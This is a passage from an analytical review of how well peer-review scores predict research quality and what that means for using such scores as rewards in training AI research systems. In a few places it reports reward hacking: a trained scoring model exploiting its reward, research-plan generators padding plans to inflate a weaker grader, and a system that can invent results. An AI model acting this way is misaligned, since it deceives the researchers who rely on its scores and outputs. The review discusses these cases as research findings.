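Two teams drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same data on grant review. NIH ranks applications by percentile, and lower percentiles are better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that a score one standard deviation worse, about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer related patents. These differences remained after controlling for the applicants' previous achievements.

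Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the percentile explained only 0.8% of the variation in citations. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

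The two results are compatible. Even within the top 20 percentiles, grants received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each percentile point worse they scored. A ten-point gap would therefore mean 96 fewer citations, compared with a median of about 128 per grant. This average difference is large, but individual grants vary so much that a grant's score is almost useless for predicting its citations. Part of the difference may come from timing, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations per paper.

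Lindner and Nakamura think that studies of funded grants can't properly test the scores. In the two years they examined, 97% of funded applications scored in the top 30 percentiles, so the range of scores was severely restricted. NIH also made about 15% of its awards out of score order and negotiated changes to projects after review, especially projects with worse scores. A project's citations may therefore reflect improvements made after the original proposal was scored.

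Neither analysis supports a simple pass-or-fail gate. Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top 2 percentiles had significantly more citations than the rest, and the earlier analysis found the steepest relationship among the best-scored grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that panels are best at ranking applications at the very top and in the lower-to-middle range, and worst around the funding cutoff. The success at the top could partly reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of established scientists to get more credit for similar work. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* also reports more citations for the better-scored half of 227 grants from a different programme, but citations varied widely among grants with similar scores.

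### What an extra point is worth as a reward

In the 2014 data, two extra points on a paper's average score went with about 0.46 standard deviations more citation impact near the bottom of the scale, but only about 0.16 among accepted papers. These rough estimates use the spread of 1.31 points from the best-of-100 example, and the second is very uncertain. They suggest that a rise from 3 to 5 is modest evidence of a better paper and a rise from 7 to 9 is weak evidence.

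The definitions of the top scores also suggest that review is a pass-or-fail gate rather than a ranking of quality. On the 2014 form, a 7 meant the reviewer would vote for acceptance, and a 9 meant the reviewer would "fight for acceptance". These scores differ mainly in the reviewer's enthusiasm, which another committee often won't share.

A reward model also has few high scores to learn from. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the share of ICLR papers with a first-round average of 6 or more fell from 21% in 2023 to 13% in 2025. A system that pushes its scores well above that level relies on the reward model where training examples are scarcest, and Gao and colleagues attributed most of the overoptimisation they measured to unfamiliar outputs.

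A developer could give full credit for improvements up to the acceptance threshold and little or none beyond it. Many current systems would lose little under this rule. Human experts gave CycleResearcher's best-of-100 papers an average score of 4.8, which is still in the range where a higher score is more likely to mean a better paper. But the correlations behind that claim come from papers written by people, and a system can also raise its score from 3 to 5 by fixing only the faults that reviewers notice.

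## One overall score or separate scores for each criterion

When a paper's overall score rises from 3 to 5, a developer can't tell from that score whether it rose because the authors repaired a broken experiment or because they rewrote the introduction. Separate scores for each criterion could show which change raised it. They could also serve as separate rewards, so that good writing no longer makes up for bad science. Whether this works depends on how reviewers arrive at the separate scores.

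### How several judgments become one number

Suppose that two reviewers read the same two papers and agree on every criterion, using ICLR's scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

| Paper | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polished but unsound | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rough but important | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The first reviewer gives soundness 60% of the weight and the other criteria 20% each, so the polished paper scores 2.2 overall and the rough one 2.8. The second reviewer gives contribution 60% and the other criteria 20% each, so the polished paper scores 3.4 and the rough one 3.2. The reviewers prefer different papers even though they agree on every criterion score.

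The philosopher Lee (2015) named this problem in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*. Commensuration means converting different qualities to a single scale, and Lee describes how it can go wrong. An individual reviewer may weight the criteria idiosyncratically, or differently for authors they are prejudiced against. Reviewers as a group may also use weights that work against the goals of science. Lee's example is an analysis of 32,546 NIH grant applications from 2010. A one-point change in the score for approach, which covers methods, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for innovation. (The 6.7 is large for a nine-point scale, probably because NIH multiplies the final score by ten.) Lee argues that NIH must give novelty enough weight to meet its stated goal of fostering creative discoveries.

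When overall scores serve as a reward, the way reviewers as a group weight the criteria is a bigger concern than differences between individual reviewers. Those differences are part of reviewer noise and average out over many reviews. A reward model trained on overall scores learns the group's weighting, and no one can tell from the data whether that weighting is good.

### Learning the community's own weighting

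In 2013, the organisers of the AAAI conference told reviewers how to turn eight criterion scores, each from 1 to 6, into a recommendation, because they wanted "exciting but imperfect papers" to beat safe ones. A paper earned a strong accept if it had at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that a paper with a 5 for clarity and below-average scores for everything else would qualify. Many reviewers ignored the instructions, but a training procedure would apply the rule exactly, and clarity is probably the easiest of the eight criteria for a language model to improve.

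Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the weighting from the reviews instead. They look for the function *f* that minimises the sum of |*y* − *f*(*x*)| over all reviews, where *x* is a review's criterion scores and *y* is its overall score. The only restriction is that a higher criterion score can never lower the result. Each review then gets *f*(*x*) as its overall score.

Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute differences over squared ones because squared differences give reviewers a reason to exaggerate. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, minimizing squared differences gives the mean, 0.5. The first reviewer could raise the result to 1, their true score, by reporting a 2. Minimizing absolute differences gives a median, which an extreme score can't move in this way. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of such formulas, only this one matches the reviewers'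 recommendation when they all agree, never ranks a paper below one with worse recommendations, and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criterion scores.

They applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Its top-ranked papers had a 79.2% overlap with the accepted papers. Different weightings can't explain all of the mismatch, because the real decisions also drew on discussion and the reviewers' written comments.

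Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used a related method on 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026. Contribution supplied 47% of the criterion scores' power to predict the overall score, followed by soundness and then presentation. An extra point on one criterion added about 1.2 points to the overall score when the other criteria stood at 3 or 4, but only 0.4 when they stood at 1 or 2, so the overall score was not a weighted sum. Because a weakness on one criterion limits how much a strength on another raises the overall score, using a single overall score gives some protection against papers that are good at only one thing.

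The overall score in a typical review was 0.8 points away from the one its criterion scores implied. Kitch and Shah estimate that 16% of decisions would change if every review followed the community's function and the conference accepted papers strictly by average score. Both figures probably overstate the effect of personal weightings. ICLR allowed only even scores from 0 to 10, so a reviewer who followed the function and then rounded would still be off by roughly half a point on average. Reviewers can also depart from the function for good reasons that no criterion covers.

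Learning the weights doesn't settle which weights are right. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) found in *No Agreement Without Loss* that meeting some of the conditions Noothigattu and colleagues impose means capturing less of what most reviewers agree on. Heesen (2022) argues in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* that grant reviewers often can't avoid this bias. A developer can at least choose the weights openly, if the separate scores measure what their names suggest.

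### Halo effects between criteria

Presentation came last in Kitch and Shah's analysis, but good writing may also raise the scores for soundness and contribution. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Edward Thorndike documented it in 1920. A rater forms a general impression and lets it colour every separate judgment. In the notation used earlier, the score for criterion *j* is then

score*ⱼ* = *mⱼ* + *h* + *eⱼ*

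where *mⱼ* is the paper's merit on that criterion, *h* is the general impression and *eⱼ* is noise.

The halo remains when criterion scores are added together, because the reviewer's overall impression, *h*, is the same in each of them. Suppose the impression accounts for a fifth of the variance in each score, and the rest is merit that is uncorrelated across criteria. The impression then accounts for half the variance in the sum of four scores. Adding more reviewers won't remove the part of *h* that they have in common, such as a liking for fluent prose.

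Measuring a halo in paper reviews is difficult because a paper's merits tend to go together. A careful group may both run good experiments and write well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated the halo for 12 language models that graded student essays, using a statistical model to account for each essay's quality. When a model gave all its sub-scores in one answer, a common impression influenced them. Asking for each sub-score separately halved this effect. The models' halo was not clearly larger than that of trained human graders, though one of the two comparisons suggested it might be.

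*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) takes the same precaution by normally having language models judge one criterion at a time. This takes more computing, and human reviewers can't do it because they have read the whole paper before scoring anything. An automated reviewer still gets the same polished text for each criterion, which may be why separate questions removed only half of the halo in the essays.

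### Three numbers from the 2014 form

On the 2014 NeurIPS form, the scores for possible impact and reviewers' confidence predicted accepted papers' citations better than the overall score did. Cortes and Lawrence also report how well the two committees agreed on each score.

| Number on the form | Correlation with citations, accepted papers | Correlation between the two committees |
| --- | --- | --- |
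| Overall score | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Possible major impact | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The committees agreed most on the overall score, which predicted citations worst. Part of this contrast comes from restriction of range, since the last column also covers rejected papers. Still, a developer who chose a reward for its consistency would have picked the overall score.

Confidence scores from two separate sets of reviewers correlate at 0.39, so confidence must depend partly on the paper and not only on the reviewer. This fits Cortes and Lawrence's view that confidence reflects clarity. Popularity could also be the explanation, because a fashionable topic has more experts to review it and more people to cite it. Either way, confidence is only weakly related to citations, since a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation in them.

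Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the programme committee agree on a rule for combining the scores. This would keep each reviewer's own weighting of the criteria out of the combined score, but it leaves open which rule to use.

### Sums, minimums and floors

Three simple rules can turn criterion scores into a reward. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A minimum takes the lowest score. A floor rejects any paper scoring below a set level on a chosen criterion and ranks the others by their sum. The table adds a third paper to the earlier two and uses equal weights and a soundness floor of 3.

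| Paper | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Sum | Minimum | Sum with floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polished but unsound | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | Rejected |
| Rough but important | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Competent but modest | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Each rule ranks a different paper first. The polished paper has the highest sum because its presentation and contribution scores make up for an unsound result. The modest paper has the highest minimum, since bad writing lowers the minimum as much as a bad experiment does. The rough but important paper wins under the floor. A single overall score leaves the choice of rule to the reviewers, and a reward model trained on those scores learns whatever they do on average.

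Giving soundness more than one and a half times the weight of presentation fixes this case by putting the rough paper ahead of the polished one. But to guarantee that the other two criteria can never make up for a lost point of soundness, soundness would need more than three times their combined weight, and they would then hardly affect the overall score.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. If three papers score (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2.4, 2.4) on two criteria, no choice of weights puts the balanced paper first, but ranking papers by their lower score does.

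A floor gives the system nothing to learn from if every draft fails it, because every draft then gets the same reward. Noisy scores can also let unsound drafts pass. If an unsound draft has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, about five of 100 unsound drafts will pass, and the one with the highest total score will be selected. A floor that works well for a conference, where each paper gets one attempt, can therefore fail under best-of-*n* selection.

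### Steering between novelty and feasibility

Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained a separate reward model for each criterion. Their system reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea, consisting of a method and an experiment plan. They trained it first on 1,000 ideas extracted from ICLR papers, then by reinforcement learning with rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness (the chance that the idea will improve results).

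A language model, Llama 3, produced most of the labels behind these rewards. Li and colleagues used human reviewers' novelty scores for papers from 2023, but the 2024 reviews had no such scores, so Llama 3 supplied them from the abstract, related work and review comments. Reviewers in neither year had scored feasibility or effectiveness, so Llama 3 produced all of those labels. An advantage of the effectiveness labels is that Llama 3 had access to the paper's experimental results, while the reward model has to predict success from the idea. The feasibility labels cover few infeasible ideas, because researchers had already carried out nearly every project in the data.

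For each criterion, training also produces a controller, a matrix that adjusts the language model's internal activations. If *M* is the vector of activations in a layer, the system replaces it with

*M* + ε₁*W*₁*M* + ε₂*W*₂*M* + ε₃*W*₃*M*

where the matrices *W* belong to novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and each ε sets how strongly one of them acts. In the dynamic version, a small network chooses new values of ε before each sentence, so that the method can lean towards novelty and the experiment plan towards feasibility. GPT-4 scored the ideas from the version built on Llama 3 as follows.

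| Controllers in use | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Novelty only | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility only | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Effectiveness only | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| All three, fixed | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| All three, dynamic | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Each controller mainly changed the score for its own criterion, and novelty and feasibility traded off against each other. Human experts confirmed part of the improvement. They scored the dynamic version higher than the version without controllers for novelty (5.7 against 5.2) and feasibility (6.4 against 5.7). GPT-4's scores for effectiveness had risen by half a point, but the experts' scores did not rise (5.4 against 5.5).

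Li and colleagues argue that a single summed reward would have worked worse because, when novelty and feasibility pull the model's parameters in opposite directions, the two cancel and the update helps neither. This is true, but the system adds its controllers together when it writes, so opposite adjustments can cancel there too. The clearer benefit of separate rewards is that a user can change the balance between criteria without retraining the model.

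### Rubrics taken from published papers

A newer approach replaces broad criteria with a checklist for each task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract from each of a set of published papers a research goal and ten things a good plan must include. They then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans for 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. Only the grader was given the checklist, which made grading easier than writing.

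The reward was the share of ten checklist items that the plan satisfied, minus a penalty for plans over 750 words. To satisfy an item, the relevant part of the plan also had to meet seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and being cost-efficient. The reward therefore adds up the items, but failing any guideline fails the item. Both the checklists and the guidelines helped in tests on a smaller model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as a stronger grader, the smaller model's plans satisfied 12.0% of items before training and 29.7% after. Training without the checklists gave 20.9%, and training without the guidelines gave 19.8%.

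In the human evaluation, 25 experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated 84% of the checklist items as at least necessary for a good plan. They also compared the plans on separate criteria.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
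| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without unnecessary complexity | 36.4% |

In the 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals. This is good evidence that separate, specific criteria can improve research plans as judged by experts. Nobody carried out the plans, so the comparison isn't evidence about the results they would produce.

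### Criteria that the reviewer can't judge

The low feasibility figure is the most useful for judging whether separate criteria prevent gaming. The reward already included cost-efficiency as one of the seven guidelines. During training, the model's own grader rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less so. Listing the criterion didn't help because, according to Goel and colleagues, the grader judged cost poorly.

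The soundness score could fail in the same way. Reviewers who don't check a proof or rerun an experiment have to judge soundness mostly from the text. Suppose only a quarter of the soundness score reflects actual soundness and the rest reflects presentation. The polished but unsound paper then scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 for soundness, and the rough one scores 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. With a floor of 3, only the unsound paper now passes. CycleReviewer came close to this when it gave drafts with invented results about the same soundness score as human preprints.

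Novelty is hard to judge for a different reason, since it depends on knowing what others have done. In the human evaluation of LDC, experts agreed less about novelty (kappa of 0.41) than about effectiveness (0.65) or feasibility (0.70). Each evaluation took about three minutes, too little time for a literature search. The novelty reward model's scores also correlated least with the experts' scores, at 0.74 compared with 0.83 for feasibility.

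Separate scores can also reflect prejudice. *NIH Peer Review* reports that criterion scores completely account for racial disparities in overall scores at NIH. Whatever their cause, the disparities were already in the criterion scores, so a better rule for combining those scores wouldn't have removed them.

Training can produce a better judge for each criterion, but the judge can learn to game its own reward. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained models to score scientific text one aspect at a time against written criteria. In early runs, some models tried to exploit the reward with answers that dealt only with the scoring criteria, and the researchers added a penalty for answers that were too short or too long.

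Separate scores make gaming easier to notice when a better grader is available. Goel and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger grader on each guideline and found that their overall scores began to diverge after about 120 training steps. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, so they used the model from step 100. The comparison required a grader stronger than the model being trained. No such grader exists for the most capable models, and Goel and colleagues say that human experts would have to do the checking.

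## Reviewers' preference for conventional and well-written work

Scientists have long complained that reviewers favour conventional ideas, and many authors pay for language editing, hoping that good writing will raise their scores. If reviewers share these preferences and the preferences are unrelated to merit, they are part of the shared bias *s*, which averaging over reviewers can't remove. But both preferences could also be fair, because an untested idea is more likely to fail and a clear paper is more useful to its readers.

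### Lower scores for the most novel grant proposals

The most direct evidence on whether reviewers prefer conventional ideas comes from a grant competition at a US medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with the organisers to assign reviewers to proposals at random. The competition drew 150 short, single-author proposals for research on endocrine disease, and reviewers didn't see the applicants' names. Each of 142 medical researchers scored about 15 proposals, from 1 to 10, for their likely impact on patients, care or research.

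Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They counted a proposal as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. After controlling for topic, the author's record and features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel. Most of this gap came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, those with a little more novelty tended to score higher.

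The estimate is less solid than "experiment" suggests, because Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random, but not novelty. They had the control data only for proposals from within the university, which supplied 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 reviewers each, that is roughly 49 proposals. Without any controls, the gap shrank to 0.25 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, so a missing control is unlikely to account for it. That is reasonable, but with so few proposals and so many controls, the size of the penalty depends heavily on the statistical model. The Innovation Growth Lab, summarising the team's 2012 working paper, gives a more modest figure of 4.5 percentile points lost in expected rank for a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty.

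Doubts about feasibility would justify the penalty, but according to the same summary they could account for only a minority of it. Self-interest doesn't explain it well either, because reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest proposals scored about a point lower than the most distant, and this effect is causal because assignment was random. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults in work they know well, and that they misjudge very novel work because they have to stretch existing knowledge to cover it. They concede that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on average.

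Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. The penalty therefore looks like part of *s* rather than noise. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that no amount of averaging would remove it.

### Novel papers and late citations

Judging whether a penalty for novelty is deserved requires knowing how novel work turns out. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed the citations of 661,643 papers from 2001, across all fields, for 15 years. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave each paper the score

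novelty = Σ (1 − cos(*i*, *j*))

where the sum runs over the paper's new pairs of journals *i* and *j*. The cosine is close to 1 when other papers usually cite the two journals alongside the same third journals, so a pair from neighbouring fields adds little and a pair from distant fields adds almost 1. About 89% of papers had no new pairs and scored zero. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field.

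| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers, compared with papers that had no new pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Among the 1% most cited | 57% higher |
| Among the 10% most cited, rather than the middle 80% | 18% higher |
| Among the 10% least cited, rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by their own field | No clear difference |
| Among the 1% most cited by other fields | 95% higher |

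Highly novel papers were thus risky, but on average they did better in the long run. Over periods shorter than three years, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. For example, a 2004 paper on imaging brain tissue slice by slice, which combined materials science with neuroscience, did not reach the top 1% of biology papers until 2012. A reward based on two years of citations would therefore steer a system away from such work.

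The difference between fields may matter more for peer review, because reviewers usually come from a paper's own field. Within their own fields, highly novel papers were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited for the first seven years, and only as likely after that. A reviewer who accurately predicted how colleagues in the field would receive such a paper would have no reason to give it a high score.

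Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (average recent citations per article) about 17% lower than that of comparable papers. They take this as a sign that leading journals resist novelty. As with the grant proposals, the result depends on controls, since without them the average Impact Factor is higher for highly novel papers. The data also contain no rejected papers. If journals demand more of novel work, the novel papers they accept will be unusually good, and the later success of those papers is weak evidence of how good a typical novel submission is.

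*Higher novelty, longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) summarises a study of 700,000 publications in which more novel papers took longer to handle. Resistance to novelty could explain the delay, but so could careful checking.

### More acceptances for novel papers at 49 journals

Data on rejected papers suggest a different conclusion. For *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained review files from the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and from 47 physics journals, covering about 27,000 analysable manuscripts. They too used pairs of cited journals, but measured how rare each pair was compared with chance. They scored a paper's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its typical ones, so a paper can score high on both, for instance by adding one surprising source to an otherwise standard reference list.

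Journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. The most conventional fifth had a larger advantage over the least conventional, at 19.9 points, although *Cell* preferred less conventional papers. Papers that cited an unusually wide range of journals did worse, which may reflect a bias against interdisciplinary work.

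Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the journals with data on recommendations, reviewers were about equally positive about novel and other papers, though reviewers for the physics journals slightly favoured novelty. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* 18 points more often. A model trained on reviewers' scores would therefore learn to be nearly indifferent to novelty, because those scores don't include the editors' preference for it.

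The study's main weakness is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they left out most rejected papers that they couldn't trace to a later publication. At *Cell*, they couldn't trace 46% of rejections. If novel rejected papers were more likely to be missing, the sample would overstate how open journals were to novelty. They think a severe distortion is unlikely, partly because the novelty of the original manuscripts also predicted acceptance in a subset of *Cell* submissions.

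Humans seem to have favoured novelty in at least one set of grant proposals too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Diogo Machado of 139 Austrian proposals, in which human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. It also cites work by Shin and others in which language models focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts did. Machado calls the study a "small-sample evaluation" in its title, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the contrast suggests that replacing human reviewers with an automated one could create a conservative bias that the humans didn't have.

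### Why the studies disagree

The studies used the same word for different properties, and they looked at different stages of research.

| Study | Work judged | What made it novel | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Short grant proposals | Many keyword pairs with no precedent | Lower scores, mainly for the most novel fifth |
| Wang and colleagues | Published papers | First-ever pairs of cited journals, especially distant ones | Less prominent journals than expected, and late citations |
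| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Papers submitted to journals | Some rare pairs of cited journals | More acceptances, mostly because of editors |
| Machado, cited by Liu and colleagues | Grant proposals | High novelty ratings from people | Selection more likely by humans, but not by GPT-4o |

A proposal in which most keyword pairs have no precedent is unfamiliar throughout, whereas a paper with a few rare pairs of cited journals may be mostly familiar, with one new element. Reviewers could dislike the first and accept the second without contradiction. This would also fit the finding that scores in the grant competition rose with novelty and fell only when novelty was extreme.

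Human ratings of novelty are also vulnerable to the halo effect. "Novel" is a compliment in science, so someone who likes a proposal may rate it as more novel for that reason. If the same people rated the Austrian proposals and chose among them, some of the agreement between their ratings and choices came from this effect. Counting keyword pairs avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish original ideas from odd ones.

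Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation based on timing, taken from a model by Gross and Bergstrom. By definition, reviewers initially doubt a surprising idea. A finished paper has results that can overcome this doubt, but a grant proposal has little that can. Suppose a surprising idea is worth 10 if true and a familiar one 4. An unbiased reviewer who gives the surprising idea a 20% chance of being true and the familiar one 80% values the proposals at 2 and 3.2, and funds the familiar one. If good experiments raise those chances to 70% and 95%, the papers are worth 7 and 3.8, and the same reviewer prefers the surprising one.

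On this account, reviewers can fairly prefer conventional proposals, without the bias that Boudreau and colleagues suspected. If this is right, a reward should discourage novelty most when it scores ideas and plans before anyone has run an experiment, as the rewards used by Li and colleagues and Goel and colleagues did. Even an ideal judge would then lean towards the familiar. A reward for complete papers should do so less, provided that the results are real. This may not apply to CycleResearcher, which could invent whatever results would make its ideas persuasive.

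Reviewers may be comfortable with new elements in a familiar form but wary of work that is unfamiliar throughout, especially before there are results. Together the studies give little support to the claim that reviewers always penalize novelty. The grant competition and the 49 journals were in medicine, biology and physics, though, and reviewers in machine learning may have different tastes.

### The effect of language editing on a paper's score

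Unlike novelty, the quality of a paper's writing can be improved while the rest of the paper stays more or less the same. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, took 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand and had two professional editors improve each one. The editors spent about six hours per paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that any had been edited.

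A separate panel of 18 writing experts rated the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations better written. Feld and colleagues asked the economists about academic quality, and they rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference and 4.1 percentage points more likely to expect a good journal to publish it. The gains were largest for papers that had been badly written.

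An advantage of 0.2 standard deviations is small for any one paper. If scores follow a bell curve and a different economist reads each version, the edited version scores higher about 56% of the time. This is close to the rate for the padded reference list in the earlier example, which was enough for a system to learn from.

The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to a first screening than a full review. A reviewer who works through the whole argument might care less about the introduction. But the editors were not economists and barely changed the later sections, so a more thorough rewrite might have had a larger effect.

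Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment on how scientists respond to better writing, and its result was the opposite of theirs. In 1980 Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the clearer versions. The study by Feld and colleagues deserves more weight because it is larger and better designed, and used whole papers and professional editors.

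Structure may also matter in grant proposals. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, proposals that opened with an overview or introduction scored about 1.85 points higher than others, with the same controls as before. Each extra figure was associated with a score about 1.1 points lower. These numbers are much weaker evidence than the editing experiment, because only about a fifth of proposals had such an opening and authors who write one may also plan better research.

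### Is it fair to reward clear writing?

Some of the 0.4 points may be a fair reward for a better paper rather than bias, even though the editing left the research unchanged. Readers get more from a paper they can follow. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment by Freeling and others in which undergraduates understood clearer scientific abstracts better and were more confident that they had understood them. NeurIPS also treats clarity as a separate criterion.

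There is also a less direct defence. Someone who understands a problem well can usually explain it, and someone who took care over the text may have taken care over the data. Clear writing is then evidence about things that the reviewer has no time to check. Unlike the first defence, this one depends on how papers get written. In the notation of probability,

odds that a well-written paper is sound = odds for any paper × P(well written | sound) / P(well written | unsound)

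Suppose that half of all papers are sound, and that 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 67% chance of being sound, so it is sensible for a hurried reviewer to give good prose some credit.

Though sensible on average, that inference unfairly penalizes people who do good research but struggle with English. Only four of the 22 students in the editing experiment were native English speakers. Feld and colleagues worry that science loses contributions from researchers who can't write well in English or afford an editor.

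### When fluent prose costs nothing

A language model can now do in seconds the editing that took the two editors six hours. Suppose that, as a result, 95% of sound papers and 90% of unsound ones are well written. The ratio of these rates falls from 2 to 1.06, and if half of all papers are sound, a well-written paper has a 51% chance of being sound. Reviewers can still defend a preference for clear prose on the grounds that it helps readers, but mostly not on the grounds that it indicates soundness. Those who give good writing as much credit as before are now all making the same mistake.

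Scores in a large European fellowship programme have risen, as we would expect if this argument is right. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that about 20% of proposals for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships used to fall below the 70% quality threshold, but only about 5% do now. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, notes that the distribution was very stable from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025. Bulla and Mikula argue that, because of AI, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance, and that reviewers can no longer rank the many proposals near the top. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, and some applicants may have used AI to improve the science as well as the wording.

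The evidence from US grants is more mixed. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis by Yifan Qian and colleagues of proposals to two federal agencies. At NIH, proposals with stronger signs of AI involvement were more likely to win funding, and those that were funded produced more papers, but not more highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, AI involvement was not significantly related to funding or the number of papers. Researchers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, the extra papers suggest that NIH reviewers were not rewarding polish alone.

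At both agencies, the AI-assisted proposals also tended to be closer to recently funded work. Northwestern University's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that researchers had changed what they proposed as well as how they wrote it. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* quotes the study's warning that AI could pull proposals "toward the centre of existing funding patterns". Writing help from a language model may therefore make proposals more conventional, and at NIH, at least, reviewers did not mark such proposals down enough to cancel their advantage.

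Reviewers don't always prefer writing that an AI has polished. In *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (2024), human reviewers gave lower grades to proposals that ChatGPT had adjusted, while ChatGPT's own grades did not change significantly. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and today's models write better. But reviewers who learn to recognise AI style may start to mark papers down for it, and that shared bias would be no fairer than a preference for well-written work.

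How this preference affects an AI research system depends on what the developer compares the system's papers with. If the developer compares only drafts from the same fluent model, good prose adds about the same amount to each score and doesn't affect which draft scores highest. The editing experiment also suggests that a system that already writes well gains less from writing better. The preference becomes a problem when the developer compares the system's papers with human ones, or with an acceptance threshold set in earlier years. Reviewers scored those earlier papers when good prose was still some evidence of good research, and a reward model trained on their scores can learn to give the same credit to a system that produces good prose without effort.

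## Reviewers' preference for positive and expected results

In an honest experiment, authors choose the question and methods but not the result. Researchers have sent reviewers versions of the same study with different findings to measure how much the result affects a review.

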